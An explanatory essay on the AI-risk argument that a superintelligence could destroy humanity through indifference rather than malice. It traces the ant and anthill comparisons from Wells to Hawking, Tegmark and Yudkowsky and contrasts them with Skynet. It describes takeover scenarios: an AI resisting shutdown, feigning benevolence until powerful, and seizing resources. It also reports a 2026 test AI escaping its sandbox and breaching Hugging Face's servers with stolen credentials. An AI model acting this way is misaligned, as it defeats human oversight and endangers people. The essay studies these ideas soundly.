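# Indifference, not malice: ants and anthills in warnings about AI

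## What view of dangerous AI were the ant comparisons meant to replace?

Several well-known warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) claim that a machine far more capable than people could destroy them without wishing them any harm. In a reply to a teacher that Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose hill stands on land that a hydroelectric project will flood. The entrepreneur Elon Musk used the example of a road crew with an anthill in its way, in a 2018 documentary that SmartCompany quoted. Yudkowsky (2008), a theorist of AI risk, made the point without ants, writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you contain atoms that it can use for something else. In a later exchange with an economist, he said that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", a line that Caplan (2016) printed.

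The machine in these warnings is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. Malice means wanting harm to someone for its own sake, while indifference means giving someone's welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. Indifference is different from ignorance. The dam builder may know that the ants are there, and may even have a survey that counts them, but still give them no weight when deciding where the water goes.

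Hawking and the others needed such images because most of their audience already had another one in mind, and it came from the cinema.

### Skynet

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, the United States entrusts its defences to a computer network called Skynet. According to a soldier from the future, Skynet became intelligent, came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war and sent machines to kill the survivors. When the survivors began to win, it sent a cyborg back in time to kill their leader's mother. Most of the film is about this cyborg, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

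*James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press article, retells the story of Skynet from *Terminator 2* (1991). Skynet takes over strategic decisions from humans, learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet attacks Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will hit the United States, and three billion people die.

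The story was older than Cameron's film. Watts (2024), in *The Terminator at 40*, names Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, both about inventors who lose control of what they have made, and HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Cameron's film, which earned more than twelve times its $6.4 million budget, gave the fear its everyday name, Skynet. For people who follow popular culture, AI "has long been synonymous with Skynet", according to Reason's short review of the film, *The Terminator* (2024).

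People now use the names "Terminator" and "Skynet" for things that have little in common, and Kellman and Bahr give several examples. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", by which he meant weapons that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. A Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name, Lavender, which is an Israeli military system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that human analysts examine the targets independently. In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and 22 July became "Skynet Day". Selva was describing a problem of law and command, Lavender is a scoring tool, and the OpenAI system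 did something that its makers had not anticipated.

To most people, the name "Terminator" suggests that AI becomes dangerous when it gains consciousness, turns hostile and attacks people, usually with robots. This popular "Terminator picture" does not match the film in every respect.

### Consciousness, robots and evil

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* identifies three misconceptions in this picture: that the dangerous machine is conscious, that it is evil, and that it is a robot. The institute thinks an AI could be a grave danger without being any of these. It is a think tank that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, and its president is Max Tegmark, who republished Hawking's answers.

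The institute first rejects the idea that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. If a driverless car runs you over, it makes no difference to you whether the car has subjective experiences. The institute also argues that a machine can have goals without having experiences, which some people deny. Its example is a heat-seeking missile, whose flight is most simply explained by the goal of hitting its target. A pilot chased by one is in danger whether or not the missile feels anything. Consciousness might still matter indirectly, if conscious machines turned out to behave differently from unconscious ones, but the danger would still come from their behaviour.

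A dangerous AI doesn't need a robot body either. A superintelligence with an internet connection could outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers and manipulate political leaders, and it could pay or trick people into doing physical work for it. The Future of Life Institute observes that humans control tigers by being smarter, even though tigers are stronger. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small piece of evidence for this view, since it took only stolen credentials and internet access. This doesn't make armed machines harmless. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous weapons as one of the two most likely routes to disaster, so the institute disputes only the idea that the danger has to come in that form.

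The institute calls the idea of evil AI "another red herring". A superintelligence is by definition very good at attaining whatever goals it has. If those goals leave people out, its skill is what endangers them. The institute illustrates this with the dam and the anthill, as Hawking did.

The argument makes two separate claims. The first is that disaster does not require malice. The example of a dam that floods an anthill shows, at least as a matter of logic, that a capable agent can destroy weaker creatures without any ill will. The second is that AI will not in fact be malicious. The Future of Life Institute holds that there is no reason to expect an AI to become intentionally benevolent or malevolent. That is a forecast, and the anthill example cannot support it. If some future machine did turn out to be spiteful, the forecast would be wrong, but the first claim would still hold.

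People who share the institute's worry have often been scornful of the film version. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper made fun of stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. The writer Sam Harris, talking with Yudkowsky in 2018, called spontaneous malice in machines a cartoon fear. A writer using the name skluug cites both remarks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and thinks Piper and Harris get the *Terminator* films wrong. In the first film, Skynet kills people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them, and in the second it fights back when they try to switch it off. Skluug suggests that the speech about humanity as a plague comes from *The Matrix*. HAL 9000 doesn't hate the crew either. It turns on them because they talk of shutting it down, which it believes would endanger the mission.

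The dialogue of the two films supports skluug's reading. Skynet shows no malice in the strict sense, because it never wants harm for its own sake. One of the institute's own examples is very close to Cameron's plot. It imagines a superintelligence whose ambitious geoengineering project wrecks the ecosystem as a side effect, and which then comes to "view human attempts to stop it as a threat to be met", as Skynet does.

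Skynet still differs from the dam builder because it targets its victims. It wants people gone because of what they might do to it. The dam builder isn't targeting the ants, which can neither help nor hinder the dam and would drown even if they were friendly. The ant comparison therefore removes the hatred in the popular picture of dangerous AI, and also the fear that drives Skynet in the actual film. Advocates keep insisting that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and skluug suspects they do so out of embarrassment, because people find the plot silly and advocates do not want to sound silly too.

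### The quarrel with the press

The Future of Life Institute blames journalists for much of the misunderstanding. It says many AI researchers roll their eyes at the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and have lost count of similar articles. These articles typically show an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon and suggest that robots will rise up because they have become conscious, evil, or both. The institute jokes that such articles are rather impressive because they sum up so briefly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about.

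The Future of Life Institute had some reason to be annoyed by press coverage. Its open letter about building safety into AI, published early in 2015, was mild in tone. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter and its research document remarkably even-handed, and criticized the headlines that other outlets had put on the story. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Fortson, who interviewed him for The Times of London, that he gives no interview until the paper agrees not to put a Terminator on it. Fortson found this slightly ironic, because Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film made with the institute, in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen. Fortson also admitted that his own newspaper had recently run a review of Russell's book with a Terminator robot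 beside it.

People with very different views of AI's dangers shared this complaint. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, a 2019 report on the release of another sequel, several researchers said the films mislead the public, mostly by making people fear something unreal. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was not going to happen. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thought superintelligence was very far off and wanted more attention on how people abuse the technology. Both were judging the systems of 2019, which could beat people at the board game Go and recognise faces but did not break into other companies' servers. Russell and Yudkowsky disliked the same pictures for nearly the opposite reason. They thought the danger was real and feared that a chrome skeleton would make it look ridiculous. A person's opinion of the Terminator picture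 is therefore some evidence of what motive they expect an AI to have, but very little evidence of how likely they think disaster is.

Such pictures still appear despite the complaints. In a September 2026 article for the technology site VentureBeat, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) told readers to worry less about AI wiping out humanity than about humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans. The article's illustration, which VentureBeat made with an OpenAI image generator, shows a robot staring at knives.

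### Malice, malfunction and competence

The teacher who wrote to Hawking said "The Terminator Conversation" came up in every class on AI. The teacher thought evil machines were a media invention, and that the real danger was that AI, like any complex program nobody fully understands, would do something unpredictable in some rare case. In the answer that Tegmark republished, Hawking agreed about the media but wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Malice, unpredictable behavior and competence are three different explanations of how an AI might do harm, and they are easy to confuse.

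Cars can illustrate all three explanations. A driver who swerves to hit an enemy on the pavement acts from malice. If the brakes fail and the car hits the same man, the cause is malfunction, because the car did not do what its makers designed it to do. The Future of Life Institute gives an example of the third explanation, competent pursuit of a goal that leaves people out. A passenger asks an obedient intelligent car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and arrives quickly but covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Nothing is wrong with the car. It did exactly what the passenger asked, but the request left out comfort, the law and everyone else on the road.

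The difference between the last two matters most when machines improve. Better engineering makes brakes fail less often, but it also makes the airport car faster. Anyone who thinks of AI danger as a malfunction will expect progress to reduce it, but Hawking's answer implies that progress increases the danger when the goal is wrong. The teacher's letter describes both kinds of danger, since it also mentions software ruthlessly optimising a function that people wrote, which is much closer to the airport car than to the brakes.

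Russell thinks that AI already causes harm through competence, in the programs that choose what people see on social media. He told Fortson that the companies earn revenue from clicks on advertisements, and that the way to get those clicks turns out to be promoting inflammatory posts beside them. The programs arrived at this method without malice or any understanding of human psychology. Russell also holds them partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism, which is a much bigger claim than the example needs. It is enough that a system can make people angrier because its goal doesn't count their anger as a harm.

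The misuse that worries Franzen and Bengio is a separate matter, because a person supplies the motive and uses the AI as a weapon. When an AI acts on its own, the damage alone seldom shows why the AI caused it. Kellman and Bahr call the system that broke into Hugging Face "rogue", a word that could describe a machine that meant harm, one that had broken down, or one that was doing its job too well.

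## Where did the ants and "the AI does not hate you" come from?

Writers compared people to ants at the mercy of a greater intelligence before electronic computers existed. The most famous early example is H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which the greater intelligence is Martian. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, which begins "The AI does not hate you", has a separate history that starts in 2006 with his long chapter on AI and catastrophe.

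### The artilleryman's ants

In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, published as a book in 1898, Martians land near London and defeat almost everything the British army sends against them. Late in the story, an artilleryman who survived the fighting tells the narrator, "It never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants." Ants, he says, build cities and have wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way, "and then they go out of the way".

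The soldier is talking mainly about weakness. In a war each side can hurt the other, but the Martians have lost only one Martian, by what he considers an accident. His ants have also done nothing to provoke the men, who want the ground the ants are on. Hawking's dam and Musk's road describe the same situation, with an AI in place of the men.

The artilleryman then corrects his comparison, saying "We're eatable ants." People who clear an anthill have no use for the ants, but he thinks the Martians want humans for food. He expects them to catch people systematically, store the best in cages and perhaps make pets of a few. That is closer to farming than to road building. It also anticipates Yudkowsky, whose AI destroys people because they are made of useful material. Unlike an AI that wants only atoms, though, a farmer has a reason to keep the herd alive.

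The soldier's plan for survival depends on the Martians losing interest. He means to live in the drains under London with a band of followers, stealing nothing and keeping clear of the invaders. He thinks the Martians won't hunt people down if they have all they want and see humans as "just harmless vermin". He suggests that people might have pulled through if they had been the size of ants, but that civilisation is too bulky to hide.

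Wells gives the reader reasons to doubt this man. In a week he has dug a burrow scarcely ten yards long, which the narrator thinks he himself could have dug in a day, and the work soon gives way to champagne and cards. The narrator stops believing in the grand plan, but he had found nothing to say against the reasoning about the ants.

### De Garis and the machines that look down on us

A hundred years later, ants appeared in the warnings of Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist in Kyoto who was trying to build a brain for a robot kitten. He wanted the brain to have 40 million artificial neurons, Bashor reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999). In June of that year The Observer, a British newspaper, quoted de Garis as saying that machines might come to see people "merely as ants".

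De Garis explained the thought at length in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001). "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. He argues that nobody could be certain that artilects would respect humans as their parents. For an artilect, talking to a human might be like a human talking to a rock. The machines might find people too inferior to worry about, and human survival might be "a matter of supreme indifference to them".

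De Garis then writes that a mosquito consists of billions of cells, each as intricate as a city, and that no twentieth-century scientist could have built one. People swat it anyway because they see it as a pest. De Garis thinks they have similar attitudes when they tread on ants during a walk in the forest or flush spiders down the plughole.

These cases are less alike than de Garis suggests. Someone who swats a mosquito has noticed it and wants it gone because it bites, which is closer to Skynet's reason for attacking people than to the dam builder's. The walker in the forest wants nothing from the ants and may not know they are there. De Garis uses all of these cases to support the fear that artilects might wipe out humanity, but walking in forests has never come close to wiping out ants. Carelessness like the walker's can explain casualties, but extinction would require something more,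 such as a decision that people are pests or a project that takes up all the space they live in.

De Garis usually compared humans to pests. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), the machines might decide that humans are "so inferior and such a pest" that they should exterminate them. In *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*, a news article that someone forwarded to a mailing list in May 2000, de Garis warns that an artificial brain could develop contempt for its puny makers. The word "contempt" may be the reporter's, but it fits much of de Garis's own writing. Contempt is a feeling about somebody, so it differs from indifference. De Garis had come closer to Yudkowsky's later argument in 1989, when he imagined machines that had lost their sympathy for people and faced a shortage of materials. They might then remove the hungriest of the inferior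 species to reduce the "ecological load".

De Garis also feared a war among humans that would leave billions dead. He expected humanity to split into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects almost as a religious duty, and "Terrans", who would be ready to kill to prevent it. In his 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, the Terrans' main argument is the fear that artilects would exterminate people as pests. They hope the machines will instead leave the planet in search of bigger things and ignore "puny humans". As in Wells's drains, people would be safe because they were beneath notice.

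When de Garis asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40. De Garis counted himself in both camps. In *Building Gods* he wrote that never creating an artilect would be a greater tragedy than the loss of the human species, since one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He therefore accepted the same ranking he feared the machines would apply. The small animals in his warning stand for low rank, and the warning depends on the machine caring about rank, or at least losing interest in its inferiors as people do.

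### Yudkowsky's warning about human motives

Yudkowsky thought that people had no good reason to assume this about machines. The draft of his chapter is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). The finished version, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), appeared in the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

The draft opens with a warning against anthropomorphism, the expectation that nonhuman things will have humanlike properties. People evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. Doing the same with a machine also produces an answer, but there is no reason to trust that answer. Yudkowsky's film example is Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, who is supposed to be an artificial intelligence. He seems calm until he vents his disgust with humanity,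 and then his face shows the expression for disgust that all humans share.

An older example comes from pulp science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman rather than a fact about his own mind. Yudkowsky imagines challenging the artist, who replies that an intelligent insect would soon notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. This reply repeats the mistake, because an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want different tastes.

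Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in more than one place and attend to several events at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God saves someone from drowning, they described a God who was in one place at a time and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They also pictured it as humanlike, though less strongly than the first group pictured God.

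The experiment tested ideas about place and attention, so it supports a warning about motives only indirectly. But it shows that people can believe one thing about a nonhuman mind and picture another. Someone who believes that an AI needn't hate anybody may still picture Skynet when imagining the disaster.

The warning applies to kind machines as much as to hateful ones. Yudkowsky describes the range of possible minds as a huge map on which all of humanity fits into a tiny circle, and says that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia". If this is right, nobody can say what "AIs" in general will want. He uses the name "Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of arguing that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The argument leaves out whether the machine would want to bake them. Another of his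 examples is the claim that people should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky fears that outcome, but he objects to inferring what the machine will do from what it could do alone.

Yudkowsky's best example of a powerful process without human feelings is natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings without a mind. Many biologists before the 1960s expected it to do nice things and thought up elaborate reasons why it would, but they were disappointed. Natural selection, he writes, "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". Without the last clause, a reader who has just given up the idea that nature is cruel might conclude that it is harmless.

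### The sentence about atoms

The atoms line has the same structure and comes much later, in the ninth section of the draft, where Yudkowsky asks how quickly an AI could gain power over the physical world. He supposes that it thinks a million times faster than a person, so one week gives it about 19,500 years of thinking time. Human factories and couriers would be far too slow for such a machine, so it would first try to get what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to act on a large scale at its own speed.

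Yudkowsky's main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things from atoms and can copy itself. An AI that had worked out how proteins fold might get some simple protein machines by courier and use them to build better ones, all in about a week. He admits that he has merely thought this route up, but argues that a mind with thousands of years to think would look for another route if this one were blocked.

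An AI with such tools "need not bother with marching robot armies", blackmail or economic pressure. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He says this would be fatal for people if the AI did not specifically consider the effect on living things. He then writes "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and adds that you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". He continues that you have already lost by the time you finish thinking that you should do something.

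In the passage, people die because the AI is using all the matter there is, including theirs. Taken alone, the line can sound as though the AI wanted human bodies in particular, which would be odd, since all the people alive make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The passage also supplies what was missing from the cheesecake argument. The AI needs no motive that concerns people if it has a goal that more matter would serve and no reason to spare them.

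The comparison with natural selection is limited because an AI might have a mind, while natural selection has none and so cannot hate anyone. Yudkowsky himself says that minds vary too widely for anyone to generalise about them, so a hateful AI must also be possible.

In the draft, "the AI" also has a narrower meaning. It refers to an "unFriendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for one whose makers have failed to give it goals that are good for people. His next paragraph is about a Friendly AI with the same tools, which could solve any problem that can be solved by creative thinking or by moving atoms. Curing cancer would be a small part of what it could do. When people quote the line without this contrast, "the AI" sounds like it means every AI.

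Yudkowsky compares species a little further on, but to make a different point. A wolf can't understand how a gun works or what effort goes into making one, and he uses this to show how far a superintelligence might exceed human understanding. His line about atoms explains why it might kill people without any feeling about them. The ant comparison makes both points, because the ants can't understand the dam and the builder doesn't care about them.

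### How the line changed

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) makes the argument under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". The paper came from Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It dismisses as science fiction the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status as a primate might. It warns instead that people need scarce resources that AIs may use for other purposes. An AI might, for instance, take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

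An AI that took the energy people live on would kill them without having to take their bodies apart. This is closer to the anthill example, where the ants die because someone has another use for the place they need. But Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough, since people who saw through it could destroy it. This differs from the anthill example, because a dam builder doesn't have to deceive the ants. An AI may be indifferent to people's welfare and still pay close attention to what they can do to it.

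The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-edited the 2008 collection, developed the idea about atoms in *Superintelligence* (2014). GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises his example. An AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement in mathematics, turns the solar system into a computer, including the bodies of "whomever once cared about the answer". Yudkowsky's "something else" is now a particular task, and the AI carries it out faithfully, at the expense of the people who wanted it done.

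Yudkowsky made the line more exact in his 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan. His example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate you, he wrote, but your atoms could become paperclips, so leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost". A reader of the 2006 version, in which the AI *can* use your atoms, might hope that it won't bother, but in the 2016 version it has a reason to, because sparing you would mean fewer paperclips, and paperclips are all it cares about.

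Caplan answered this point with one word, "Agree", but he was still unworried because he doubted that AIs would gain abilities rapidly or far surpass people. He found it plausible that some would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because governments would make them so on purpose, and this scared him no more than existing un-nice governments did. A reader called John objected that Caplan had agreed too quickly, since the paperclip example seems to imply that anyone could make a dangerous AI by accident.

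Another reader, mjgeddes, mentioned both the atoms and the ants, and used the ants to argue against Yudkowsky. He quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had argued that very smart AIs would be interested mainly in one another, much as humans are interested mostly in other humans and not in ants. Schmidhuber added that people are far smarter than ants but exterminate only the few that invade their homes. Mjgeddes thought it just as plausible that an indifferent AI would ignore people and move into space. The Terrans in de Garis's paper hoped for the same outcome, which assumes an indifferent AI, as Yudkowsky's fear does.

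The journalist Tom Chivers took the first words of the line as the title of his 2019 book about Yudkowsky and his circle, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Readers who know the full sentence will recognize the start of a threat, but because the title omits the part about atoms, others could take it for reassurance.

In a 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky quoted the sentence in a slightly different form, in which the AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you". This version starts by ruling out the hope that a clever machine will be kind. He also changed "but" to "and", so the clause about atoms reads as one more fact instead of a surprise. More importantly, he restored a condition that people had left out when quoting the sentence: the AI lacks any care for people or other sentient life. He said that builders could in principle give an AI such care but did not yet know how. In the same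 article, he asked readers to visualise a "hostile superhuman AI" as an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed. "Hostile" is an awkward word for something that neither loves nor hates, unless it describes what the AI does rather than what it feels.

Two years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), its central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a web page that summarises the book, quotes its prediction of AIs that "will not hate us" but will pursue "weird, strange, alien preferences" until humanity is extinct. This version replaces the atoms with an account of what such an AI would want, which draws a good deal on the map of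 possible minds in the 2006 draft. Prometheus Root's paraphrase is that the AI would kill people because they "happen to be in the way", the same reason the artilleryman gives for what happens to ants.

The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, departs somewhat from the anthill comparison. Its page *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* argues that an AI with the wrong preferences would get more of what it wants by taking over, and that a smart enough AI would recognise this. It denies that the problem is a "petulant temperament" that engineers could iron out. Such an AI has a reason to subvert people, so they matter to its plans in a way that the ants never mattered to the plans for the dam. It has the same reason as Skynet to strike first, but does not act out of panic.

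The book's title gives the outcome and leaves out the motive, the reverse of what Chivers had done. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," Yudkowsky told Albergotti in an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). But he thought that somebody, at some point, had to say what was happening and then see how the world responded.

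## What did Hawking and Musk say, and what were they answering?

Hawking compared people to ants in October 2015, in a reply to a teacher who had never believed in evil machines, so his answer had to do more than correct the Terminator image of AI. Musk began using the anthill comparison later, after several years of comparing people to pets.

### Hawking and the teacher

The teacher wrote to Hawking through an "ask me anything" session on Reddit, a discussion website. Guests at these sessions usually type replies live for about an hour, but Hawking was paralysed by motor neurone disease, so the organisers gave him much longer. According to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking on Reddit*, readers could post questions and vote for their favourites from 27 July to 4 August 2015, and Hawking would reply over the following weeks. The session was part of a campaign by Nokia and WIRED. According to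 a press release for the campaign, AECCafe's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About Future Technology*, users posted more than nine thousand comments, and within days the session was the third-largest in Reddit's history.

Hawking chose which questions to answer, and the moderators of Reddit's science forum posted his replies on 8 October. Their note is archived as Hawking (2023), *Science AMA Series*. He had about two months to settle the wording, so "isn't malice but competence" was not an offhand remark.

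The teacher taught AI, machine learning and robotics, and told students that the media had exaggerated the danger and that software had no motives, sentience or "evil morality". Some students disagreed because they had read about Hawking and Musk, whom the press often presented as believers in evil AI. The teacher knew that the open letter Hawking had signed did not express that belief. The teacher asked Hawking how he would present his own beliefs to the class, whether their views could be reconciled, whether it was naive to dismiss Terminator-style AI, and what morals to teach.

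Hawking's reply, which Tegmark republished, begins "You're right", but he was agreeing only that the media misrepresent people. The teacher had already rejected the hostile machine that the students had read about, and feared a malfunctioning one instead. Hawking rejected both, because the machine he feared is "extremely good at accomplishing its goals". His disagreement with the teacher is easy to miss because he mentions malice but not malfunction.

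Hawking and the teacher were still fairly close in their views, since the teacher had also mentioned software that ruthlessly optimises whatever people tell it to. But the teacher found the software's lack of motives reassuring, while Hawking was not at all reassured by a lack of malice.

Hawking explained why with the example of a dam. He put the reader in charge of a "hydroelectric green energy" project and said the reader is "probably not an evil ant-hater". Readers can check this against their own feelings more easily than they could check a claim about a machine's feelings. If Hawking had chosen a casino, readers could have blamed the ants' deaths on greed, but here both the person and the purpose are respectable. The ants die because their nest is in the area to be flooded, not because anyone steps on it, and drowning them does nothing to help the project.

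Hawking then wrote, "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants," and asked the teacher to get students thinking about how to make AI beneficial as well as how to create it. This request makes sense only because people will build the machine, whereas the ants had no say in who designed the dam or how the designer's mind worked.

The dam example doesn't explain why a machine would want anything that people need. Hawking dealt with this in two other answers. A biologist had objected that living species compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that an AI might have no interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that nobody should assume an AI has the goals of an evolved creature. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's view that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. Hawking added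 that this "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

In the same session, Hawking said that an AI that could improve itself without human help might end up exceeding human intelligence by more than human intelligence exceeds that of snails. Like Yudkowsky's wolf comparison, this one illustrates a gap in ability. It is not about motives. Hawking also said that AI researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take, and advised people not to trust anyone who was sure that it would or would not arrive in their lifetime.

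When asked about unemployment, Hawking said that most people could end up miserably poor if the owners of the machines lobbied successfully against sharing the wealth. In that case the harm comes from ordinary human self-interest rather than the machines' goals, since the machines do what their owners want.

### Whose dam was it?

Max Tegmark published the example of the dam and the anthill nine months before Hawking's answers came out. Every year the website Edge put one question to scientists and writers, and for 2015 it asked what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people sent in essays that January, according to *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015). Tegmark's essay, *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), listed eight badly informed views that he thought were drowning out a sober discussion. The sixth was "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent". Tegmark agreed,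 but replied that an AI's goals might one day clash with yours. People don't generally hate ants, he wrote, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

Tegmark first used the comparison to answer people who thought there was nothing to worry about because machines are not evil, which is roughly what the teacher on Reddit was telling students. The Future of Life Institute later used almost the same sentence to answer people who were afraid of evil machines. The comparison works for both groups because the ants die without anyone hating them. It can show frightened readers that hatred is the wrong thing to look for, and relaxed readers that machines could harm them without it.

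Tegmark told a longer version to the journalist David Pogue, who printed it in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Tegmark asked whether Pogue would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk "just for kicks", and Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric plant that would bring green energy to a large region of the United States, and discovering an anthill in the middle of the flood zone just before turning the water on. Tegmark said that flooding the anthill would not make Pogue "an evil ant-killer", because the ants would die only as a result of his goals not being aligned with theirs and his being more powerful. Tegmark wanted people to design AI "so that we don't end up being those ants".

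This version contains nearly everything in Hawking's answer. Pogue also quoted Tegmark in a column, apparently from the same conversation. A blogger had copied the column by 22 September, under the title *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), so Tegmark had very probably told the full story at least two weeks before anyone could read Hawking's answer.

In *Life 3.0*, his 2017 book about the future of AI, Tegmark reused Hawking's sentence about the green energy project almost unchanged. In a later passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence" and then mentioned flooded anthills. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* has two anthill passages, one very close to Hawking's answer and the other to Tegmark's essay for Edge. The page is undated, but a blogger reposted it in February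 2018, so some version existed by then.

| Date | Text | Project | Word for a person who hates ants | Wish at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Tegmark's essay for Edge | hydroelectric dam | none | none |
| October 2015 issue | Scientific American's interview | hydroelectric plant, green energy | "evil ant-killer" | not to end up as "those ants" |
| 8 October 2015 | Hawking's answer, as Tegmark reposted it | hydroelectric green energy project | "evil ant-hater" | not to be in the position of "those ants" |
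| 2017 | Tegmark's *Life 3.0* | hydroelectric green energy project | "ant hater" | not to be in the position of "those ants" |
| Undated, online by February 2018 | Future of Life Institute's page, passage nearest to Hawking | hydroelectric green energy project | "evil ant-hater" | not to be in the position of "those ants" |

Hawking's answers and the institute's page share more than the anthill. Hawking told another questioner that research should start now "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". The same advice appears on the institute's page, which describes the people about to switch the machine on as programmers "drinking Red Bull". Tegmark probably wrote much of the page, since it repeats, with small changes, what he wrote for Edge about humans controlling tigers and about building more intelligent "quark blobs", and one paragraph uses "I" instead of the institute's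 usual "we".

Tegmark and Hawking knew each other well. In 2014 they published an article with Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek that described AI as potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Tegmark used that phrase again in his essay for Edge, and Hawking used it on Reddit. By May 2015 Hawking was on the institute's scientific advisory board (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking AI speech*). Musk was also an adviser and had given the institute $10 million.

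The dates make it very likely that the dam came to Hawking from Tegmark, but they don't show how. Hawking may have liked his friend's example and borrowed it. Tegmark or someone else may have helped draft the answers, which would be unsurprising given how slowly Hawking had to write. Hawking's replies to the biologist and another questioner contain the same three sentences about Omohundro, so he or whoever helped him was willing to reuse text. Or Hawking may have thought of the dam himself and mentioned it to Tegmark before January 2015. The Reddit moderators credited the answers to Hawking without describing how he wrote them. When Tegmark reposted them four days later, he didn't mention that he had used the dam example too.

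None of this weakens the argument, and Hawking put his name to it, whoever wrote the words. But Hawking, Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute did not arrive at the ant comparison independently, so treating the flooded anthill as an idea that Hawking and the institute each had is almost certainly counting one idea twice.

The passage appeared again, almost unchanged, in Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*. The book was unfinished when he died in March 2018, and colleagues and family completed it for publication that October. Its inclusion of the passage shows that the people closest to his work regarded the words as his, but not who first wrote them. The book leaves out the teacher, so its readers see competence contrasted with malice but have no reason to suspect that Hawking was also disagreeing with the teacher about bugs.

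### Harris's building

The writer Sam Harris used ants differently in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that people don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them: "We step over them on the sidewalk." But when ants seriously conflict with one of our goals, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm".

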